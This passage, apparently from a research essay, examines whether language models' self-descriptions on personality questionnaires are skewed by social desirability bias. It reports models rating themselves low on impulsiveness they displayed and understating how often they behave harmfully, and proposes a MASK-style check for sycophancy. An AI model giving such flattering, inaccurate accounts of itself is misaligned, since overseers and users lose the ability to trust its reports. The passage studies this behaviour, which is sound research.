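The direction of the errors is more informative, because poor self-knowledge alone should make some models look better than they are and others worse, whereas social desirability bias should make most of them look better. The impulsiveness result suggests social desirability bias, since all 25 models described themselves as low on a disapproved trait that many of them showed. The finding that models understate how often they behave harmfully also suggests it. Contreras's comparison can't show an error that most models share, because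 it measures each model against the group average.

Even a consistent lean towards flattering answers could be either impression management or something closer to self-deception. To tell them apart, researchers could borrow the logic of MASK and ask a model, in an ordinary conversation, to predict how it would respond to a particular user who disagreed with it, then check the prediction. If the model correctly predicted that it would give in, but denied on a questionnaire that it was sycophantic, poor self-knowledge would not be a good explanation for the denial.
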